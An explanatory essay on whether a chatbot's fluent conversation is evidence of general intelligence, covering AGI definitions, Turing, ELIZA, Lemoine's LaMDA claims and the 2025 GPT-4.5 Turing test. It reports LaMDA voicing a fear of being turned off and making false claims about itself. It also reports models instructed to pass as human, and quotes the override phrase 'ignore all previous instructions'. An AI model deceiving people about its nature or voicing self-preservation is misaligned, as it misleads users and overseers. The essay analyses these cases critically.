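# Whether a chatbot's intelligent behaviour is evidence of general intelligence, and why users and specialists judge it differently

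## What is inferred from a conversation

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in text or speech. Most chatbots now consist of a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text, and an interface around it. Users often credit chatbots with knowledge, understanding or intelligence, mainly because the conversation goes well. Long before computers existed, philosophers argued over whether good conversation is proof of a mind. The argument became practical when millions of people began asking chatbots questions.

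Suppose someone asks a chatbot why road crews spread salt on ice, and then whether sugar would work too, and everything it says in reply is correct. It says that dissolved salt lowers the temperature at which water freezes. Sugar would also work, it says, but poorly, because the effect depends on the number of dissolved particles and a gram of sugar supplies far fewer than a gram of salt. It adds that sugar would make the road sticky.

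The user might draw any of three conclusions from the same few sentences. The most modest is that the chatbot knows why salt melts ice. A bolder one is that it understands freezing, and so could also work out how calcium chloride would perform or why salt stops working in extreme cold. The boldest is that anything able to talk like this could do most of what a person can do.

### How a language model comes to write fluently

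*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) adopts a common definition of a language model as a network trained only to predict strings of text. Developers split a huge amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability, and it repeats this step an enormous number of times. To write, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

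That produces a system that continues documents. To make it answer questions, developers usually train it further on examples of good replies, people's ratings of its answers, and mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Rapaport's definition omits this later training. The omission matters because developers have then trained the model to reach correct solutions, not just to sound plausible.

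The network could produce the same salt answer in different ways, and neither stage establishes which one it used, because the training score depends only on the output. It could do something close to recall, since many pages explain road salt and the comparison with sugar is a standard exercise in school chemistry, though the user may not know that. It could also use some internal representation of how particles affect freezing, which would also work for substances that no page discusses.

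Concluding that a system cannot understand anything because it "only predicts the next word" would be just as hasty. Rapaport compares that description to saying that he is firing neurons while he writes his essay, which is true but omits the fact that he is writing an essay. The user also cannot settle the matter by asking the chatbot how it reached its answer. The explanation is more generated text, and Rapaport points out that it may have played no part in producing the answer. He adds that people's accounts of their own reasons may have the same defect.

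### Understanding, competence and general intelligence

For testing purposes, understanding is the ability to use what one has learned beyond the form in which one learned it, by explaining it in other words, drawing consequences from it, applying it to a new case and noticing where it fails. Some philosophers require more, such as a connection between words and things in the world, or conscious experience. Rapaport favours a criterion from the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who in 1969 required an intelligent entity to have an adequate model of the world and to answer questions using that model. He doubts that LLMs meet it, but concedes that their abilities advance almost daily and that his list of abilities they lack may already be partly out of date.

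Linguists distinguish performance, what a speaker does on a given occasion, from competence, the underlying ability that would explain it. Performance can understate competence, as when a tired chemist garbles an explanation of how road salt works, or overstate it, as when a child recites the same explanation perfectly from memory. Observers see only performance, so they have to infer competence from a pattern of it. The pattern is stronger evidence when the tasks vary and some are new to the person or system.

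General intelligence is the ability to solve many different kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. A small sample of a person's behaviour is some evidence of it, because people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Psychologists call the common factor behind this correlation *g*. Someone who explains freezing well will therefore tend to do better than average at unrelated mental tasks. But researchers have to measure whether a machine's abilities correlate in the same way, and a user who assumes that they do is applying a finding about humans to a system built quite differently. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that researchers have debated general intelligence in machines largely without reference to this work on human testing.

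### Definitions of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence at about the human level. Definitions differ on what a system must do to qualify, and most fall into one of three groups.

Some definitions of intelligence are based on adaptation. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions by psychologists and found that most describe an individual who pursues goals in surroundings nobody could fully anticipate. They condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

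The formal version adds up an agent's success over all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Simple environments carry more weight, but a high score requires success across a great many environments. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding K. Legg and Hutter's verbal argument for the formula applies more directly to chatbots. They hold that solving a hard problem immediately reflects experience, while intelligence shows in how quickly an agent learns to deal with a problem it has not met. On this view, a prompt, correct answer about road salt from a system trained on a large share of the world's writing would be mostly evidence of experience.

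Other definitions take human abilities as the standard. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this description, arguing that a standard centred on humans and on mental tasks is not general. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the human standard measurable. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it divides into ten abilities worth 10% each, adapted from the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. In a short conversation, a user can easily see how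 well a chatbot reads and writes but has almost no chance to notice that it cannot store new memories.

The remaining group defines AGI by the work a system can do. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), which reports that the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI. A chat provides little evidence that a system meets this standard, since most paid work involves carrying a task through over days or months, with other people and with consequences for mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude economic value from their definition, so a system could in principle meet either definition before the other.

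Whether a chatbot counts as generally intelligent can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychological testing and on efficiency in learning new skills, and remained undecided under the economic definition for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and no one has independently repeated the exercise. Still, the paper usefully points out that phrases such as "better than the average human" don't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions, and the same is true when a user concludes that a chatbot "could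 do most things a person can".

### Descartes and Turing on conversation

René Descartes thought people could always tell a machine from a human being by talking to it. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he granted that someone might build a machine that uttered words, even one that cried out when touched in a certain place. But he denied that it could vary its words to reply to the sense of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human beings can. He argued that reason is a universal instrument that serves on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, and no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements for all the occasions of life. He expected machines to do some things better than people but fail at others, and he took these failures to show that machines did not act from knowledge.

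Descartes based his case on flexibility and treated speech as evidence of it. His argument wrongly assumes that a builder must supply an arrangement for every occasion. Nobody writes an LLM's replies in advance, and a single trained network answers questions that its developers never considered. This defeats the argument that no machine can converse flexibly, but it does not show that anything that converses flexibly has the universal instrument Descartes had in mind.

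In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a conversational test to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". The test adapts a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. Typing hid the players' looks and voices, and the questions could cover nearly any subject. Turing's own examples include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem.

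Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. It took longer, and the usual reference for an LLM that passed is a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Turing knew that the game might be unfair to machines that think differently from people, but he thought this wouldn't matter if a machine succeeded.

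The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected that a machine could not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of felt emotion and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that other people think either, and that people get around this with a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He then compared his game to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a student has understood something or learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a machine why it wrote "summer's day" and not "winter's day", and keeps pressing. The comparison supports Turing's test only when the judge questions the machine in this way. Five minutes of friendly talk do not test understanding, and a machine can win the game by passing for human even if its answers are wrong. In Turing's sample dialogue, the answer to the sum is wrong by a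 hundred, and he later says that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose.

### Fluent talk as evidence

An observation supports a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the observation (the prior odds) by this ratio gives the odds after the observation.

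In an invented example, an observer gives a system a 5% chance of having general intelligence before talking to it, which is odds of 1 to 19. A system with general intelligence has a 0.95 probability of talking fluently. If a system without it has a probability of only 0.001, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.001, or 950, and fluent talk raises the odds to 950 to 19, or 50 to 1. If developers have learned to build systems by training on text, and a system without general intelligence now has a 0.5 probability of talking fluently, the ratio is 1.9, and fluent talk raises the odds only to 1.9 to 19, or 1 to 10.

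| | Before text-trained systems | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of general intelligence | 5% | 5% |
| Probability of fluent talk with it | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of fluent talk without it | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | 950 | 1.9 |
| Probability after hearing fluent talk | about 98% | about 9% |

The conversation is the same in both columns, but the number of other ways it could have come about has changed. In these terms, Descartes put the probability that a machine without reason would talk fluently close to zero, and for three centuries people had little cause from experience to disagree. The habit of judging minds by speech worked well when only people talked, but it can mislead someone who talks to a chatbot.

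The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the same point using apples in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In his example, a shopper can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree. If the shopper learns that skilled people have been making imitation apples and that some may be on the shelf, they have good reason to stop trusting that glance, even though the apples look the same as before.

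After the first fluent answer, further ones add almost no evidence of general intelligence, because they share a cause. A system that has learned to write fluently will do so ten times as readily as once, with or without general intelligence. An observer who treated ten fluent answers as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, would multiply the odds by about 600 and arrive at a 97% probability of general intelligence. To change the odds much, the observer needs an observation that would be improbable without general intelligence, even for a system trained on most of what people have written. Success on an unfamiliar problem is the obvious candidate, but establishing that the problem is unfamiliar to the system is often the hardest part of a test.

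The figure of 0.5 is no measurement. Nobody knows the true one, and it depends on how much general intelligence is supposed to involve.

### Public impressions and technical assessments

A public impression is a belief about a chatbot that people form in ordinary use, or from what they read and hear about it. A technical assessment is a judgement based on tests designed for the purpose, with chosen questions, a scoring rule and usually a comparison with people or other systems. Rapaport draws a similar line between "credulous" judges, who chat and accept what they get, and "incredulous" ones, who probe for the features that they think intelligence requires. Incredulous judges can also be wrong, although his labels suggest otherwise, and he cites work on people who fail to credit an animal with a property that it has. A specialist's opinion is also an impression, rather than an assessment,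 if it rests only on an afternoon's chat.

Specialists also reach opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argue that it does. They rely on behaviour, according to a quotation in Daily Nous, because people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving without looking inside anyone's head. Maudlin replied that people also know how the other person came to be, and that this knowledge is part of the evidence. Rapaport also thinks that a judge has to go by output, but finds that current LLMs fall short.

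This dispute is partly about definitions and partly about the numbers. Two observers who both accept the ratio of 1.9 but start from 5% and 50% end at about 9% and 66%, without either making an arithmetic mistake. Surveys of specialists should be read with these differences in mind. In a text reposted in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen and colleagues cite a March 2025 survey in which 76% of leading researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. That was a forecast about a method, made before the models of 2026 existed, and a respondent could make it while thinking that the chatbots of the time understood a good deal.

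## ELIZA and LaMDA: users who credited a program with a mind

Programs that could keep up a conversation without understanding it existed decades before developers trained networks on text. The best known is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. Users typed sentences on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the typewriter printed the replies. Weizenbaum reported that some people talked to ELIZA as if it understood them. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, went further and concluded that his employer's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel.

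### How ELIZA produced its replies

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA in enough detail for other people to copy it. The program only rearranged text. A separate script supplied the keywords and the rules for each one, so changing the script changed the kind of conversation. The famous script, DOCTOR, made ELIZA respond roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist would, by reflecting patients' statements back to them to keep them talking.

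The program scans a sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the script's list of keywords. The largest list Weizenbaum had tried held about 50. Some keywords have a rank, and the highest-ranked keyword in the sentence determines the reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords, but "everybody" ranks higher, because Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" usually have somebody in mind. ELIZA therefore outputs a question about who in particular the user is thinking of. During the same pass, the program swaps pronouns, so that "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you". It also cuts the text at commas and full stops and processes only one phrase.

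Each keyword has decomposition patterns, which the program tries in order. A pattern consists of fixed words with gaps between them. When a pattern fits, the program splits the sentence into numbered parts, and a reassembly rule combines some of those parts with ready-made words to form the reply. If a pattern has several reassembly rules, the program rotates through them, so the same sentence gets a different reply next time.

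The sample conversation in Weizenbaum's paper includes the sentence "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The DOCTOR script, which Weizenbaum printed as an appendix, turns it into a reply as follows.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop the text before the comma, which contains no keyword | my boyfriend made me come here |
| Swap the pronouns | your boyfriend made you come here |
| Find the highest-ranked keyword | "my", rank 2 |
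| Try the first pattern: any words, "your", any words, a family word, any words | No match, since the script does not list "boyfriend" as family |
| Try the second pattern: any words, "your", any words | Match; part 3 is "boyfriend made you come here" |
| Apply the first reassembly rule: "your" followed by part 3 | YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE |

ELIZA's script does not contain the word "boyfriend". If the woman had typed that her umbrella had made her come here, ELIZA would have repeated that back to her in the same way.

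When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints either a stock remark such as "Please go on" or a reply it stored earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, the program builds a second reply from that sentence and stores it. Near the end of the sample conversation, the woman types the single word "Bullies", which is not a keyword, and ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had printed the oldest item in its store, but a reader could easily take the question for a therapist's insight into the boyfriend.

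Other apparent signs of attention also have simple causes. The woman's opening remark, that men are all alike, gets the reply "In what way". Much later she says that ELIZA is like her father in some ways, and the reply is a question about what resemblance she sees. These replies are the first and second items on one list, which the program uses for both "alike" and "like". In a second paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that any continuity readers had noticed in the conversation was illusory, except in the last reply, because every other reply used only the sentence just before it.

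Readers can check Weizenbaum's account for themselves. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that in 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written a version of ELIZA in the 1970s, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found what appeared to be a complete copy of the original code among Weizenbaum's papers. The paper also describes how the program was made to run again.

### Why the therapist role worked

Weizenbaum chose a psychiatric interview because it is one of the few conversations in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. An expert therapist and a program with no information about boats could both produce that reply, so it is very weak evidence of understanding, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Weizenbaum saw that users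 credited the other party with background knowledge and insight, and interpreted odd replies in ways that protected that belief, until they had to make too many excuses and gave up the belief.

Weizenbaum also gave ELIZA favourable conditions. He told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to step out of the role. In effect, he instructed them to be what Rapaport calls credulous judges. When they did step out of the role, he wrote, the replies deteriorated remarkably quickly.

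ELIZA's printed script contains no answers to factual questions, so a user who typed "What is the capital of France" would get "Why do you ask", and a second factual question would go unanswered too. The word "computers" has the top rank of 50, so a user who mentioned that her brother repairs computers would be asked whether computers worried her. A man who said he had never married and then complained about his wife would get "Tell me more about your family". Weizenbaum used much the same example to describe what a better program ought to notice. He thought the crucial test of understanding was whether someone could draw valid conclusions from what they were told, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything users typed. Still, a minority of judges took it for a person in the Turing test that Jones and Bergen published in 2025.

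### The secretary, and Weizenbaum's conclusions

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He did not say how many, or what he had told them beforehand.

Joseph Weizenbaum's best-known evidence is a story about his secretary. In the 1967 version, she had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and one day asked to try it. She knew it was a machine, but after a few sentences she turned to him and asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He retold the story in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a recording that the podcast 99% Invisible later broadcast, he says instead that he invited her to his office and sat her at the keyboard while he looked over her shoulder.

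The story about the secretary rests on Weizenbaum's testimony alone. He never named her, and her account is missing. Berry and Ciston (2024), who work on a project to recover ELIZA's history, considered whether she might be fictional or a composite of several users. They later said they were highly confident they had identified her. They also found that the sample conversation exists in several versions, some edited by hand. In a printout from March 1965, the woman in the conversation hopes to get along with her father, and her mother doesn't appear. The published text is therefore an edited demonstration, though the script does produce the replies in it.

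Even if the secretary said exactly what Weizenbaum reported, her request is weak evidence that she thought the program understood her. People want privacy when they write in a diary, even though they don't think it has a mind. She may only have objected to her employer reading about her troubles as she typed.

There is better outside evidence for how professionals reacted. The Open University quotes a group of psychologists who wrote, shortly after ELIZA appeared, that such a program needed more work but could become a therapeutic tool for mental hospitals and psychiatric centres. They were proposing a use for the program and need not have thought that it understood anyone. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists a third reaction among those that shocked him, the belief that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. This belief was plainly false,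 since Weizenbaum had published the program's rules.

In the 1976 book, Weizenbaum wrote that very short exposure to a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Delusion seems too strong a word for what he had observed. His users were following an instruction to pretend, and he had only a handful of anecdotes, with no count of how common such reactions were. In 1966 he had proposed proper experiments, including one that would make the program steadily worse to find the point at which people stopped believing that a human was answering. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that ELIZA was originally meant for studying how people interpret a machine, but that a copy by another programmer, Bernie Cosell, spread so widely that people came to know it as a piece of artificial intelligence.

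The book's main argument, that people should not hand over decisions that call for compassion or wisdom however well a program performs, doesn't depend on the delusion claim. Weizenbaum accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible, and the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* stresses that he attacked certain uses of it. In an earlier article, *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), he expected that specialists might soon converse with computers in ordinary language. He wrote that it would then be tempting to believe that such a computer had captured something of the essence of man, adding that "Descartes himself might have believed it."

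Later writers named the tendency the ELIZA effect. Berry and Ciston quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who defined it in 1995 as people's susceptibility to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols that computers put together. They also quote Sherry Turkle, who described a tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. The secretary may have treated ELIZA as intelligent without believing that it was. Both definitions assume that the observer is wrong, so attributing a user's belief to the ELIZA effect requires separate grounds, such as ELIZA's script, for thinking that the program lacks what the user sees in it.

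### Lemoine's case for LaMDA

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was Google's system for building chatbots on its large language models. Lemoine had worked at the company for seven years and had studied cognitive and computer science. In the autumn of 2021 he began talking to LaMDA as part of his job, to find out whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. Tiku (2022) reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that Lemoine noticed LaMDA talking about its rights and personhood and decided to press further.

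In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives his evidence, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), which is mostly an interview that he and an unnamed collaborator conducted with LaMDA. Part of the evidence is LaMDA's command of language. It discussed injustice in *Les Misérables*, explained a Zen riddle and made up a fable in which a wise owl, which it identified as itself, protects the other animals. The rest is what LaMDA said about its inner life. It described joy as a warm glow, said that it meditated every day, and claimed "a very deep fear of being turned off". In a post that SCIFI.radio quoted, Lemoine also wrote that over six months LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" about what it wanted and what rights it thought it had.

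An obvious objection is that Lemoine had asked for these answers. Early in the interview he tells LaMDA that he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and when he asks whether that is true, it replies "Absolutely". Later he says the conversation is meant to convince more engineers that LaMDA is a person. His collaborator compares it to Johnny 5, a film robot that comes to life and struggles to convince people that it is alive. Human writing includes many stories about such robots, and a model trained on it would probably continue the conversation in a similar way whether or not it felt anything.

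When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered that it thought of itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that LaMDA had been telling her what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person. This explanation undermines his own evidence. If LaMDA describes itself the way the questioner expects, it is as likely to claim to be a person without sentience as with it, and the consistency of its claims over months may only reflect that the same man was asking. Lemoine's document also notes that LaMDA's personalities could differ from one conversation to the next.

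Some of LaMDA's statements were also plainly false, such as that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family. Lemoine had noticed it claiming to have been in a classroom, and when he challenged it about making up stories, it answered that it was trying to empathise. He therefore knew that the system would describe experiences it could not have had. He needed a reason to treat its claim to fear being turned off differently, and the interview doesn't contain one.

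The interview that readers saw was also a selection from nine conversations over two days. Lemoine and his collaborator reordered some exchanges, cut tangents and reworded some of their own questions. They disclosed this, left LaMDA's words unchanged apart from joining some replies together, and gave colleagues the full transcripts. But the tangents they cut would have helped readers judge how consistent LaMDA's account of itself was.

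### Google's answer

Google spokesman Brian Gabriel told Tiku that ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". He said that such systems imitate the kinds of exchange found in millions of sentences and can riff on any fantastical topic. The Daily Wire reported a further statement in which he said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that Google knew of nobody else who had made such sweeping claims.

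LaMDA could have talked about feelings by imitation, without having any, so Lemoine could not infer from its talk that it had them. This doesn't establish that it had none. Gabriel did not say in the quoted remarks what the evidence against sentience was, and Google had an obvious interest in the outcome, but outside specialists agreed with the company. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that if researchers in the field could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Google put him on paid leave in June 2022 for breaking its confidentiality policy, and Mind Matters' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* says that he eventually lost his job over the claim. In a later interview with Futurism, he still believed that some AI systems were sentient.

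### Sentience and general intelligence

Lemoine claimed that LaMDA had feelings and was a person. General intelligence is the ability to solve problems, including unfamiliar ones, and a system could have either feelings or this ability without the other. A mouse probably feels pain but cannot do algebra, and a program might do algebra without feeling anything. Proof either way about LaMDA's feelings would not have shown whether it could handle unfamiliar tasks.

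Lemoine also made claims about LaMDA's intelligence, which were easier to check. He told Tiku that if he hadn't known what LaMDA was, he would have thought it was a seven- or eight-year-old who happened to know physics. He also said it had good ideas about how to prove that P = NP, an unsolved problem in computer science, and how to unify quantum theory with general relativity, but he offered no proof or new result that anyone could test. When Tiku asked LaMDA for bold ideas about climate change, it gave sensible but commonplace advice, recommending public transport, eating less meat, buying food in bulk and reusable bags.

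Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who had helped dismiss the claim of sentience, wrote in the *Economist* that same week that he increasingly felt he was "talking to something intelligent". He also thought that neural networks were moving towards consciousness. He was evidently willing to credit LaMDA with some intelligence while rejecting Lemoine's conclusion that it was already sentient.

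### What could be read off each program

ELIZA's rules fill only a few pages, and reading them is enough to show that the program did not understand its users. The rules contain no facts about boats, boyfriends or France, and no means of drawing a conclusion from what a user says. Weizenbaum expected this kind of explanation to stop people from seeing the program as intelligent, and wrote that a reader who had seen its inner workings would say "I could have written that".

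Unlike ELIZA's behaviour, LaMDA's could not be explained by reading its code. LaMDA told Lemoine that he could look into its programming and find variables that kept track of its emotions. He answered, correctly, that its behaviour came from a network with billions of numerical weights, and that nobody knew how to find a feeling among them. Its engineers could find out what it could do only by testing it, and the interview was a poor test because it was designed to persuade colleagues.

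Technical knowledge therefore protected Lemoine less than it would have protected a user of ELIZA. He told Tiku that he decided who was a person by talking to them, and that he had reached his conclusion about LaMDA as a priest and only afterwards tried to prove it by experiment. Months of use gave him more of the same kind of evidence. His case shows that an engineer with long experience of a chatbot can come to believe it has a mind, but he was one man among hundreds, so his case can't show how often that happens. Measuring that would take studies of long-term users. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, used to introduce him to new colleagues as Google's conscience, but when she read a shortened version of his document, she saw a computer program.

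## The 2025 Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed

Lemoine knew from the start that he was talking to a machine, whereas the judge in a Turing test is not told. In the version Turing first described, the judge also talks to a real person and can compare the two. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported what they call the first evidence that any program passes this version. The most successful program was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a repeat of the experiment with longer conversations.

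### How the experiment worked

Each judge had a split screen with two chats, one with another participant and one with a program. The judge wrote first in both. Messages could not exceed 300 characters. The program waited before each reply, and waited longer before longer replies, so that its speed would not reveal it. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which of the two was human, how confident they were and why. The median conversation lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, about half of them from the judge.

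Jones and Bergen ran the experiment first with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, who received course credit, and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge was trying to identify. Players did not learn after a round whether the judge had been right. Together the two groups played 1,023 games.

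The programs were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the earlier OpenAI model GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a 1960s program, with its DOCTOR script. ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If they could not tell it from a person, a good score for a newer program might only mean that they were guessing.

The language models also received either short or long instructions. The short version told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also gave the rules, a description of the chat window, recent news and some facts that the participants would know. The long version added a persona, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with each version, but GPT-4o only with the short one. They had chosen the persona because it worked best when they tried five sets of instructions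 on seven models.

### What a win rate of 73% means

A program's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published counts of wins and losses, combined across both groups of judges.

| Program | Students | Prolific | Overall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 67–78% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 50–62% |
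| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 28–44% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 15–30% |

Judges had to choose which of the two was human, and they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona in 73% of its games. Because they were comparing it with a real person, this does not mean that 73% of people would take GPT-4.5 for a human if they met it alone. A program would be expected to score 50% if judges guessed at random, or if it perfectly imitated an average person.

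The figure would mean something different if each judge had talked to only one partner. *Beyond Turing*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in a 2023 experiment of that kind, GPT-4 passed for human in 41% of its games and real people in only 63% of theirs. Jones explained that players expected the models to be good, so they suspected real people of being models. In the 2025 test, each judge talked to a person and a program side by side and knew that exactly one of them was human.

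Jones and Bergen count a program as having passed if judges do not identify the human significantly more often than chance. Under this rule, a program can pass because the experiment was small, since small experiments can easily miss a real difference. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against students, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above 50% in both groups, so its result does not have this problem.

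A score above 50% is odd. Discussing an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argued in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine should never outperform people at being human, and that such a result is a sign of a badly run test. Jones and Bergen reasonably answer that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a program can fit that idea better than a particular person does. Some people are also more convincing than others, and the human players, unlike GPT-4.5, had not been told to act like an introvert who uses slang.

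Judges therefore noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the human participants, but mistook it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. So "indistinguishable from a human" describes LLaMa's 56% better than GPT-4.5's 73%.

### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the other party's day or job, for example. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked directly whether the other party was human in 19%, and in 13% they tested its awareness of its situation, such as whether it knew what the weather was like. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a judge could do several of these things in one game.

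Judges often asked questions that didn't help them identify the human. They did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences, and Jones and Bergen point out that training text is full of people describing love or the wind on their faces. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a phrase like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model drop its instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

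The reasons judges gave afterwards were also mostly about manner. The largest group, 27%, concerned style, such as a typo or wording that seemed more human. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a partner who kept avoiding questions. Many judges wrote only that they could just tell. Judges were most often right when they had considered how directly a partner dealt with questions, or had noticed that a partner didn't know something. One judge correctly identified as human the partner who "didn't know something that any AI should know".

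The students judged more accurately than the Prolific workers. They asked more logic and maths questions, but this probably does not explain the gap, since they were more accurate with all but one of the strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could test one another on shared knowledge, such as current slang or where to have lunch on campus. The students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

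### From passing the test to general intelligence

Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing, and do not conclude that GPT-4.5 has general intelligence. They expect the ability to stand in for people to matter in jobs made up of short exchanges, and in fraud. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Their description fits the experiment well if "stand in" is understood narrowly, since GPT-4.5 replaced a stranger in a text chat for a few minutes and nobody depended on what it said.

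The effect of the persona is the best reason not to conclude more from the result. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the short instructions and 73% with the long ones. The network was the same in both cases, and telling a model to use slang does not make it twice as good at solving unfamiliar problems. Its win rate rose because the long instructions changed how it talked.

ELIZA's score also makes it hard to treat the win rates as a scale of intelligence. It won 23% of its games and GPT-4o won 21%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet GPT-4o can explain why salt melts ice, while ELIZA can only turn the question back on the user. ELIZA scored as well as it did because many judges picked it as the human when it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One judge thought it was being sarcastic, and another did not think an AI would be so rude.

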